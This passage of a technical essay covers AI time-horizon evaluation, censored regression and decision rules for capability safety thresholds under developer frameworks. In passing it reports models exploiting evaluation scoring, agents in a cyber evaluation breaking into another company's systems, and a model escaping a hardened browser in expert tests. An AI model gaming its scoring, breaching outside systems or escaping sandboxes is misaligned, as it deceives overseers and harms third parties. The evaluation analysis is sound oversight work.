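| Treatment of the last three models | Doubling time | Predicted horizon at month 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Points at 16 hours | 6.8 months | 38 hours |
| Censored at 16 hours | 3.8 months | about 230 hours |
| (True values) | 4 months | 192 hours |

Censored regression removes most of the error but adds little precision. With the first four models alone, the standard error of the slope is 0.22 doublings per release, and the three censored models reduce it only to 0.20. Three proper measurements would have reduced it to 0.09. The method also assumes that the trend continues in a straight line above the limit. If progress had sped up or slowed down after month 16 while every horizon stayed well above 16 hours, the reports would have been identical.

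The two meanings of "at least" also matter here. In the formula, L is the limit above which the test stops giving estimates, such as 16 hours. If L is instead a lower confidence limit, such as the 6 hours in the example test, the regression treats a model with an estimate of 17 hours as if any value above 6 would have produced the same report. An analyst who has the full results can avoid both problems by fitting the trend to each model's whole likelihood curve.

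A model with no reported estimate can't provide even a lower bound. METR publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". By August 2026, its chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and Nguyen and Fithian say the updates ended with Mythos in May. METR attributes gaps to limited capacity and warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record. Still, any rule that withholds unreliable estimates will tend to exclude the strongest models. Reporting those models as "beyond the test" would allow a censored regression to include them.

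The human times behind the tasks contain censored values too. If someone gives up on a task after 5 hours, an analyst could record that it takes more than 5 hours. METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. That is a legitimate worry, since recording a lower bound assumes that the person would have finished eventually.

### A minimum report

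An evaluator can fit everything a reader needs into a short table. The right-hand column fills it in for the example test.

| What to report | Example test |
|---|---|
| Reliability level | 50%, with the 80% horizon given as well |
| Task counts near the estimate, with results | 5 tasks within a factor of two of 17 hours (3 solved); next longest: 20 tasks of 4 hours (14 solved) |
| Interval and method | 5.3 to 1,400 hours; 95%, profile likelihood, logistic curve, one attempt per task |
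| Spread across curves | 14 to 19 hours for four two-parameter curves |
| What was left out | Tasks over 16 hours; uncertainty about the shape of the curve beyond 16 hours |

The reliability level belongs in the same sentence as the estimate, because the 50% and 80% horizons here differ by a factor of eight. Readers shouldn't count the two horizons as independent findings, since both come from the same two parameters.

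Task counts are the quickest warning that an estimate is an extrapolation, and publishing them takes no extra work. The solved and failed counts also let other people refit the curve. Nguyen and Fithian recommend going further by showing horizons with diagnostic plots. One of these plots shows each model's predicted success rate at a range of task lengths, so readers can see the whole curve and not only the point where it crosses 50%.

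Evaluators should not merge the spread across curves into the interval, because the two describe different kinds of uncertainty. The spread, 14 to 19 hours, is much narrower than the interval, and a hurried reader might mistake it for the total uncertainty. Evaluators who put the two next to each other should label both.

For a real suite, the last row will be longer. On METR's suite, it would also list errors in task lengths and failed human attempts. The kind of work matters even more, since METR's horizons come mostly from software tasks and were 40 to 100 times shorter when it applied the method to visual computer use. The evaluator should also list any runs they rescored, because one changed outcome can change an estimate substantially. METR's reviewers check for runs in which a model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and change the score where necessary.

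For readers who will see only a few sentences, the evaluator could publish this:

> The model's 50% time horizon is at least 6 hours (95% confidence, assuming a logistic curve). This test can't set a useful upper limit. The model solved 14 of 20 tasks that take people 4 hours and 3 of 5 that take 16 hours, the longest in the test. Fitted curves give a horizon of 14 to 19 hours, but those figures are extrapolations. The 80% time horizon is about 2 hours (95% interval: 0.9 to 8 hours).

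Someone who copies only the first sentence into a headline will omit that the estimate has no upper limit, so an evaluator who expects this should put the second sentence first.

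## Deciding against a safety threshold

A safety framework typically requires precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability, so the developer has to make a yes-or-no decision from an uncertain estimate. Suppose a developer has promised tighter security for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. On the example test, the estimate is 17 hours, and Fieller's method gives one-sided 95% limits of 6 and 320 hours. The threshold falls between the estimate and the upper limit, so the decision depends on which of the two the developer compares with it.

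### Four rules

| Rule | When the developer acts | Example test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate rule | The estimate is above 40 hours | 17 hours: don't act |
| Lower-limit rule | The lower limit is above 40 hours | 6 hours: don't act |
| Upper-limit rule | Always, unless the upper limit is below 40 hours | 320 hours: act |
| Cost rule | The probability of a horizon above 40 hours exceeds a level set by the costs of error | About 22%, against a level of 9%: act |

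The horizon is above 40 hours if a − 5.32b is positive, where a and b are the intercept and slope of the success curve and 5.32 is the base-2 logarithm of 40. The estimate of this quantity from the test is −0.575, with a standard error of 0.76. The probability that it is positive is about 22%, assuming that the curve is logistic, the errors are normal and every intercept and slope was equally plausible before the test (a flat prior).

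Whether 22% is enough to act on depends on the cost of two errors. A miss leaves a model above the threshold without the precautions, and a false alarm imposes them on a model below it. If P is the probability that the model is above the threshold and a miss costs K times as much as a false alarm, acting has the lower expected cost when

PK > 1 − P, or P > 1 / (1 + K)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm (K = 10), the developer should act when the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At a probability of 22%, acting is the better choice whenever a miss is more than about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

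With a flat prior, the other rules turn out to be cost rules as well, each with a fixed K:

| Rule | Acts when P is above | Costs that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-limit rule | 95% | A false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss |
| Estimate rule | 50% | Both errors are equally bad |
| Cost rule with K = 10 | 9% | A miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Upper-limit rule | 5% | A miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm |

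The estimate and lower-limit rules therefore treat a model as safe until the results point to danger, while the upper-limit rule treats it as dangerous until the results show that it is safe. This difference matters most when the test provides little information. A test with no tasks would give no estimate, a lower limit of zero and no upper limit. The lower-limit rule would then let every model through, the upper-limit rule would stop every model, and the estimate rule couldn't be applied. Even a model that solved all 125 tasks in the example test wouldn't trigger the lower-limit rule, because its lower limit would be only 16 hours.

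The next table shows roughly how often each rule would be wrong about two models that take the example test, one with a true horizon of 64 hours and the other 8 hours. The estimates use a normal approximation and the example's slope of 0.457.

| Rule | Fails to act on the 64-hour model | Acts on the 8-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-limit rule | 91% | 0.1% |
| Estimate rule | 37% | 7% |
| Cost rule with K = 10 | 5% | 44% |
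| Upper-limit rule | 2% | 56% |

No rule does well in both columns because the test provides too little information about long tasks. Choosing a different rule only moves errors from one column to the other.

The cost rule makes its assumption about costs explicit, but it also needs a prior. Under the three priors used earlier for the Bayesian intervals, the probability of a horizon above 40 hours is 6%, 15% and 26%. With K = 10, a developer would act under the second and third priors but not the first. The developer should therefore fix both K and the prior before testing the model, because choosing them afterwards would make it possible to get either answer.

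### Guard bands and shared risk

Measurement laboratories face the same decision when they check whether a product meets a specification. The usual rules are in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) that laboratories know as JCGM 106.

The simplest decision rule is called simple acceptance, or shared risk. The laboratory accepts an item if its measured value is within the permitted range, and the producer and the customer agree to share the consequences of mistakes. For a value very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%, so the parties usually cap the measurement uncertainty. In one example from the verification of measuring instruments, the expanded uncertainty (twice the standard error) may be at most a third of the permitted error.

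The estimate rule for capability thresholds is simple acceptance, usually without the cap on uncertainty. An evaluator could add a cap, for instance by requiring a standard error below one doubling. The example test has a standard error of 1.3 doublings, so it would not meet that requirement and the developer could not use the estimate rule. Shared risk also fits badly here, because a false alarm mostly burdens the developer, while a miss may harm people who never agreed to the rule.

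If one error is worse than the other, laboratories set a guard band, a margin between the limit and the value at which they act. For an upper limit T, the laboratory accepts an item only if its measured value is below

A = T − w

where w is the width of the guard band. A common choice for w is twice the standard error. If measurement errors are normal, the chance that an accepted item is really over the limit is then at most 2.3%. OIML calls this guarded acceptance, and it corresponds to the upper-limit rule.

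The margin can also go on the other side of the limit, as in the lower-limit rule. Police want to be nearly certain before they fine a driver. If a radar gun has a standard error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, they need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. This makes sense for speeding fines because punishing an innocent driver is worse than letting off one who was barely over the limit. For an AI safety threshold, failing to flag a model that is over the threshold is the worse error if it could lead to a catastrophe.

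For the example test, twice the standard error is 2.6 doublings, a factor of about 6. With a threshold of 40 hours, the developer could clear only models with estimates below 6.6 hours, and an estimate of 17 hours is well above that limit.

A symmetrical guard band can be too narrow, though. Suppose the model had solved only two of the five 16-hour tasks, with every other result unchanged. Its estimate would be 10.7 hours with a standard error of 0.95 doublings, and the acceptance limit would also be almost exactly 10.7 hours. The guard band suggests a risk of about 2.3% for an estimate at this limit. The calculation that gave 22% for the original results gives 9%, which is higher than 2.3% because the calculation allows for the horizon rising steeply as the slope approaches zero.

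If the fitted slope might be zero at the chosen confidence level, the results set no upper limit, and no finite guard band is wide enough. The developer then can't clear the model even by raising the threshold from 40 hours to 400 or 4,000. This happens with the example test's original results if the developer requires 99.9% confidence.

OIML also points out that the number of mistakes depends on the production process. A factory that rarely makes parts near the limit will rarely misjudge one. AI developers are in a worse position. Each generation of models is usually more capable than the last, so a developer that keeps releasing them will probably have one close to any given threshold at some point.

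### Checking in advance whether a test can clear a model

Before testing a model, an evaluator can work out which results would clear it. For the example test, suppose the results on the shorter tasks are as before and only the number of 16-hour tasks solved varies:

| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated horizon | Probability of a horizon above 40 hours | Upper-limit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 5.9 hours | 0.8% | Clears the model |
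| 1 of 5 | 7.6 hours | 3% | Clears the model |
| 2 of 5 | 11 hours | 9% | Doesn't clear it |
| 3 of 5 | 17 hours | 22% | Doesn't clear it |
| 4 of 5 | 32 hours | 44% | Doesn't clear it |
| 5 of 5 | 90 hours | 67% | Doesn't clear it |

The developer can clear the model at the 5% level only if it solves at most one of the five longest tasks. Profile likelihood gives the same cutoff. Under the estimate rule, the developer acts only if the model solves all five. Under the lower-limit rule, the developer doesn't act in any row.

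The evaluator can then ask how likely the test is to clear a model that really is below the threshold. By the same normal approximation as before, the chances are:

| True 50% horizon | Chance that the upper-limit rule clears the model |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 88% |
| 4 hours | 70% |
| 8 hours | 44% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The test is reasonably good at clearing models with a twentieth of the threshold horizon but poor at clearing those with two-fifths of it. If the developer expects the new model to have a horizon of about 16 hours, it knows before the first run that the test probably won't show that the model is below the threshold. It can then prepare the precautions or commission longer tasks in advance.

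An evaluator could improve the test by adding 40-hour tasks, so that a rule-out wouldn't rely on any curve. As in the bracketing check, the model would have to solve no more than five of 20 such tasks. If the logistic curve is right, a model with a 17-hour horizon solves 36% of 40-hour tasks, so it would meet that condition only about one time in five. For an 80% chance of a rule-out, the evaluator would need about 77 tasks. Timing one person on each would take more than 3,000 hours of skilled work.

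The test needs this many tasks because the example's success curve is shallow and the model's success rate at 40 hours isn't far below one half. A model with a 17-hour horizon would fail more clearly at a threshold of several hundred hours, but the tasks would be much longer.

### What current frameworks require

Developers' published frameworks don't state a confidence level for deciding that a model is below a threshold. They rely on margins, arguments and judgement.

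Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated research and development, which the company currently assesses only for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that likely include the automation of research.

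For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold increase in effective scale, a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

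Under this wording, the threshold can be crossed even if it is uncertain that automation caused the doubling, since automation only has to be a plausible explanation. But someone has to observe or expect the doubling itself, so doubt about whether it is happening doesn't count towards crossing. The July revision also excluded cases where progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

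The margin for error in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* became less specific, according to the policy's change log. The original 2023 policy included a fixed sixfold buffer. Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine the buffer's size. The same revision required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. A 2025 version let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

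Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has instead had to publish a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes it has crossed each threshold and how much risk remains. This seems closer to the estimate rule than the earlier wording was, although the reports have to cover much more than the thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. If a model scores below them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for deeper investigation, such as expert red-teaming. The framework also treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models.

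A score below an indicative threshold can clear a model on this evidence only if the threshold is low enough to allow for capability the test missed. That margin serves as a guard band. The framework doesn't specify how wide it should be, and it makes no difference once a test is saturated, because strong models exceed the indicative threshold anyway.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to the upper-limit rule. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose AI models meet their legal obligations in the European Union. Developers who sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable after including a safety margin. The margin must allow for later gains in capability,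 for tests that failed to show everything the model can do, and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past.

The code doesn't give a number for the margin either. But a developer that takes seriously the requirement to define measurable tiers can't rely on a 40-hour tier if its test ends at 16 hours, because it couldn't show that the model was below that tier. A developer that has never compared its extrapolations with later measurements can say little about how accurate they are. Under California's law on frontier AI and the EU code, OpenAI has to explain its practices to outsiders too. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for this in May, and the *Preparedness Framework* remains its foundation.

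### Acting before a threshold is confirmed

In August 2026, OpenAI applied something like the upper-limit rule to Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, based on early evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.

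OpenAI didn't wait for confirmation. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that many Astra and cyber research workloads were still on hold. (The headline refers to an incident in which AI agents, in a cyber evaluation that did not involve Astra, broke into another company's systems.)

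On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

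According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. The early precautions were justified, since the model had in fact crossed the threshold. Waiting for proof would have left it under weaker controls for more than three weeks. The case shows that a developer can act on "cannot rule out" without stopping all work on a model, but one case can't show how often the same rule would raise a false alarm.

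### Arguing from a saturated test

Anthropic dealt with its AI research threshold differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, is a long report on the model's capabilities and safety. Earlier system cards had used a set of automated research tasks for rule-outs. If a model failed them, it lacked skills that it would probably need to speed up AI research. For each task, Anthropic had estimated the scores that matched various amounts of skilled human work:

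| Task | Claude Mythos Preview | Highest mark given |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (a small, performance-critical program) | 399 times faster | 300 times = 40 hours of human work |
| Forecasting time series | Error of 4.55 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 52 times faster | Over 4 times = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | Score of 30.9 | Over 12 = 4 hours |
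| Writing a compiler for a new language | 77% of complex tests passed | 90% = 40 hours |

The model passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one, and far exceeded the highest mark on the two tasks that didn't. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer gave any evidence that the model was below the threshold, and did not use it for the decision.

The company still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff had used it extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, particularly senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer based this judgement on conversations with employees and observation of their work. The system card illustrates it with several failures. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some of them after asking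 the model to check the facts.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

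Staff experience is evidence about whether the model can replace researchers, but a model can also cross the threshold by accelerating progress. The evidence on acceleration was less reassuring because the model's gains were above the earlier trend. Anthropic therefore couldn't rule out AI-caused acceleration by showing that there was no acceleration at all, and instead argued that the gains came from factors other than AI-assisted research. It also argued that a model unable to replace most researchers could double the pace of progress only if it were extremely skilled in some narrow area, and that its staff would have noticed such skill.

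The argument about replacing staff leaves a margin for error. A model that can't do an entry-level job is well short of replacing an entire research department, so even a fairly large mistake in judging whether it can do that job wouldn't change the conclusion. Daily work also includes long, vague assignments that automated tests leave out. For this route to the threshold, the evidence is probably better than another saturated benchmark would have been.

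The survey adds little evidence. If the 18 people were a random sample of staff, the share of all staff who thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague might be as high as 24% (a one-sided 95% limit). Expecting those numbers to fall after a discussion is a reason to hold it before publishing, with people on both sides of the question. The argument about acceleration depends on an attribution that readers can't check from the survey or from examples of failures.

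The whole case depends on the judgement of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for its judgement was hard to explain to outsiders, and that it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It did not say how much less confident, so a reader can't tell whether the remaining doubt was closer to 2% or 20%, which would lead to opposite decisions under a cost rule with K = 10.

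By November, the same threshold was in dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of research acceleration at Anthropic, concluded from METR's published findings that the company had already crossed it. The April judgement may still have been right, because the models had improved since then and the cause of the faster progress may have changed. But seven months is a short time, and nobody can check how well calibrated the judgement was because it came with no stated probability.

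In the April system card, Anthropic treated a different threshold more cautiously. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the corresponding safeguards, including classifiers that check requests as they come in. The difference may be partly because these safeguards took less work to apply. The company already had them, whereas its plans for automated research include ambitious and unfinished security projects.

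### When every strong model triggers the rule

The main objection to requiring a rule-out is that old tests would soon block every strong model, dangerous or not. The example test already fails to clear four out of five models with a true horizon of 16 hours. METR could not set an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Anthropic's research suite and the original ExploitBench are also saturated. A rule that blocks every new model doesn't help a developer decide which ones need special care. A developer that stops while its competitors continue may also fall behind less careful companies, which is one reason Anthropic gives for no longer promising to meet its strictest recommendations on its own.

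This is a serious objection to a rule that offers only full clearance or a complete halt. It is much weaker if the response is graded. The cost rule gives each precaution its own threshold, because a cheap precaution does little harm when it proves unnecessary. Here are three precautions, with made-up values of K:

| Precaution | K, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act above | Example test, at 22% |
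|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 100 | 1% | Act |
| Restricted access | 10 | 9% | Act |
| Halting development | 3 | 25% | Don't act |

For the example test, the developer would monitor the model and restrict access to it but continue development. OpenAI's first response to Astra was similar. However, graded responses can be too weak. A developer that is free to set K for each precaution may choose values that never require the expensive ones, so someone outside the company should review those values.

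Clearance can also have an expiry date. Under the European Commission's code, a developer has to state the foreseeable conditions in which its case for going ahead would no longer hold. An evaluator can estimate roughly when one of those conditions will arise. If the upper limit on a model's horizon is 20 hours and the threshold is 40 hours, the margin is one doubling. If horizons double every four months with new releases, the upper limit for the developer's new models will reach the threshold in about four months. The original model may also need another test, because better software around it can improve its performance. An expiry date doesn't help with a model that the test couldn't clear, and renewals can become a formality unless each one requires new evidence.

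A duty to build harder tests addresses the cause of the problem, and the choice of rule affects whether developers want to build them. Under the lower-limit rule, a developer benefits from having too few long tasks in its test, because such a test can rarely prove that a model is dangerous. Under the upper-limit rule, the same gap keeps precautions in force, which gives the developer a reason to add the missing tasks. The upper-limit rule seems the better default for thresholds where failing to detect a crossing could be catastrophic, as long as the response is graded.

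If new tasks still take longer to build than new models, the developer can treat the threshold as crossed and try to show that its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did before it released Astra. The safeguards may still be measurable when the model's capability is beyond the test's range. In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick the model into harmful cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a score of 100% on ExploitBench, that result leaves room for the next model to do better or worse. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so the case for release also depended on the other layers of protection.

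## Gathering evidence beyond the range

If a test can't determine how capable a model is, the evaluator can give it harder tasks, study how it solved the easier ones, predict its ability from its scores on other benchmarks, or observe what it does in real work. These options are listed roughly from the most to the least direct measure of a time horizon. Each one replaces the assumption that the fitted curve continues past the tested range with a different assumption.

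### Adding longer tasks

The estimate of 17 hours on the example test has a standard error of 1.30 doublings. The table shows the effect of adding 20 tasks of one length, if the fitted curve is right. The new tasks bracket the estimate if the model solves at most five of them.

| Length of the new tasks | Standard error with 20 more | Chance that they bracket the estimate | Human time to attempt each once | Standard error if 320 hours of human time went into this length |
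|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.28 doublings | 0% | 5 hours | 1.18 |
| 1 hour | 1.29 | 0% | 20 hours | 1.27 |
| 4 hours | 1.10 | 0% | 80 hours | 0.86 |
| 16 hours | 0.79 | 2% | 320 hours | 0.79 |
| 64 hours | 0.67 | 45% | 1,280 hours | 0.99 |
| 256 hours | 0.69 | 95% | 5,120 hours | 1.2 (about one task) |

Adding 20 tasks of 64 hours roughly halves the standard error, while adding 20 short tasks hardly changes it. The 64-hour tasks help more than 16-hour ones, even though the model's chance of success on a 16-hour task is closer to 50%. This is because most of the uncertainty comes from the slope, and results from a distant length reduce that uncertainty more. If the evaluator already knew the slope, the 16-hour tasks would give a slightly smaller standard error (0.51 doublings against 0.52).

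For a fixed amount of human time, 16-hour tasks give the smallest standard error, but they almost never bracket this estimate. An evaluator who needs a rule-out should therefore include some much longer tasks, even though they add less precision per hour.

Running longer tasks also tests the fitted curve. The curve predicts about six successes on 20 tasks of 64 hours, with about a one in 1,000 chance of none. If the model failed all 20, refitting the logistic curve would give a horizon of 6.5 hours, even though the model solved 14 of 20 tasks at 4 hours and three of five at 16 hours. The evaluator should then stop using that formula and report only that the horizon is below 64 hours, which requires no curve. This conclusion assumes that the new tasks are a fair sample of 64-hour work and that their lengths are right.

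Long tasks are hard to make. An evaluator can't make a 64-hour task by stringing together 64 one-hour tasks, because many people (or many copies of a model) could do them in parallel. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic checks. If a suite contains only tidy long tasks, the time horizons measured on it may not apply to the long projects people care about.

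### Putting new tasks on the old scale

If people have completed a new task, the time they took gives its position on METR's scale. Evaluators can also place the task using AI models' results. This method, called linking, requires the old and new tests to share some tasks or some models.

With shared tasks, the analyst fits each test separately and gets two difficulties for every shared task. The two scales can differ by a stretch and a shift:

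old difficulty = A × new difficulty + B

A is the standard deviation of the shared tasks' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones, and B makes the averages match. Suppose A is 1 and ten shared tasks are on average 1.4 doublings harder on the old scale than on the new one, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Then B is 1.4, with a standard error of 0.9 / √10, or 0.28 doublings. An error in B shifts every model on the new test by the same amount, so it affects comparisons with a threshold set on the old scale but not comparisons between those models.

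Linking assumes that a shared task is as hard for new models, relative to other tasks, as it was for old models. This assumption fails if developers have trained the new models on the shared tasks. Those tasks then look easy next to the new ones, and matching them to their old difficulties places all the new tasks and models too high on the scale. The shared tasks must also be among the hardest on the old test. If they all take less than 4 hours, applying A to 64-hour tasks is another extrapolation.

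Linking through shared models has a different limit. At the example test's slope, a model with a 4-hour horizon would solve about 14% of 64-hour tasks, so older models' results give some information about those tasks as a group but little about any one of them. If no earlier model has solved a task, its estimated difficulty is infinite, just as a model with a perfect score has an infinite estimated capability. If the new model then solves that task, the evaluator has to estimate both the task's difficulty and the model's capability from that single success. Evaluators therefore still need human completion times for the hardest tasks.

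Once the tasks are on one scale, the evaluator needn't give all of them to every model. Adaptive tests choose each item according to the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to AI models:

1. Fit an IRT model to the results of 102 existing language models, giving each item a difficulty and a discrimination (its own slope).
2. Estimate the new model's ability from the items it has answered.
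3. Give it the unused item with the most information at that ability.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

An adaptive method of choosing benchmark items was tested on checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, from six language models. Because training generally makes a model better, scores should rise from one checkpoint to the next unless the benchmark is saturated. With 10 items per benchmark, the rank correlation between training order and score was 0.76 for the adaptive method and 0.48 for an existing method of choosing a small subset. With 460 items, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.88. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, the adaptive method gave more valid and less noisy results than a random sample with 50 times as many items.

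Adaptive testing makes better use of the hard items a test already has, but it can't supply missing ones. A model that is stronger than every item will solve whichever items the procedure selects, and its estimated ability will depend on the prior. The procedure also treats the item parameters as known. On the example test, it would select 16-hour tasks over 64-hour ones, which is the wrong choice if the evaluator still has to estimate the slope.

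### METR's longer suite

METR extended its suite in its update of 20 November 2026. It added longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Progress continued on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

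If "a working week" refers to the 50% time horizon, Astra's is around 40 hours. This is a useful check on the old suite's extrapolated estimate of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced about five months before Astra's release. At the new rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, 16 hours would grow in five months to 16 × 2^(5/3.6), or 42 hours. The estimate for Mythos Preview therefore seems to have been about right, though the check isn't fully independent if METR's trend includes that model. A 40-hour horizon would also match the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year.

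The evaluator depends less on the curve with the new suite and more on the task lengths. If the new lengths are as uncertain as METR's earlier estimates, a task labelled 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on difficulty estimation and human baselines, robustness checks, and an index called MCI, so the update doesn't depend on time horizons alone.

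A model might have a 40-hour horizon on software tasks with automatic checks and still be unable to do tasks that require judgement, such as designing a useful evaluation. Measuring the software horizon more precisely would not reveal this, so an evaluator who cares about automated research needs both kinds of task.

### Studying how the model solved easy tasks

A pass/fail record leaves out nearly everything the model did. Two models may both solve a 1-hour task, one by going straight to the fault and the other after a dozen wrong guesses. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) investigates whether such differences can predict performance on harder tasks.

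The study recreated saturation with past models. For each half-year, the reference group was seven or eight models from the previous half-year. A benchmark item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods received only transcripts of saturated items that a model had solved, so they couldn't use its score. The study then measured each new model's true ability with item response theory (IRT) on the remaining, harder items. It covered science, maths, coding and cybersecurity, and tried to predict the abilities of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

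| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Give every new model the average ability of the reference models | About 1.4 |
| Transcript embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) | 1.01 |
| A language model scores each transcript by itself | 1.01 |
| Simple features, such as length and style | 0.86 |
| A language model compares two transcripts at a time | 0.26 |

To compare transcripts in pairs, a judge model sets the new model's solutions against those of reference models whose abilities are known. The reference models are also used to convert the comparisons into an ability estimate. This method reduced the error by a factor of 5.3 and was the only one that significantly beat the baseline. The typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to about 0.5.

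The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes no progress in half a year. Adding the previous half-year's gain to the average would probably have done much better. The result shows that transcripts contain information about ability, but the figure of 5.3 overstates how much they would improve on a sensible forecast.

The information was spread throughout the transcripts. In maths and coding, removing any one third of each transcript made no significant difference. Removing the models' written reasoning raised the error much more, from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. In cybersecurity, removing the record of tool use raised the error just as much. The need for written reasoning limits who can use the method, because developers of closed models don't consistently share it. For the same reason, the main experiments mostly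 used reasoning models with downloadable weights.

The method was also unreliable over longer periods. When the study repeated the predictions for earlier periods in maths and science, paired comparisons failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases. In early 2025, the comparisons underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. None of the reference models at that time were reasoning models.

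An evaluator who uses transcripts of easy tasks to estimate how well a new model would do on hard ones has to assume that the two are related in the same way as they were for earlier models. This assumption is least likely to hold after a change in training methods, which is also when a sudden jump in ability is most likely. A low estimate from transcripts is therefore poor evidence for ruling out a capability, but a high one could justify ordering longer tasks sooner.

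### Converting an index into a time horizon

If a model has results on many other benchmarks, an evaluator can try to predict its time horizon from them. The best-known summary of such results is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory (IRT) to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Because the benchmarks have many tested models in common, evaluators can extend the scale with a new, harder benchmark without rerunning the old ones.

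Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how the group built a similar index for mathematics. It first estimated each model's ability θ from results on individual questions, then rescaled the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150:

score = 130 + 20 × (θ − θ_Sonnet) / (θ_GPT-5 − θ_Sonnet)

Two models fix the whole scale, so any error in the estimated gap between them causes larger score errors higher up the scale. If the estimated gap is 10% too small, a model that should score 170 gets about 174.

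An index can also have too few hard benchmarks. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the ECI based on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but it warned that few of them were hard enough to calibrate Mythos Preview's score tightly.

To convert an index into hours, analysts fit a line through models that have both an index score and a measured horizon:

ln(horizon) = c + k × index score

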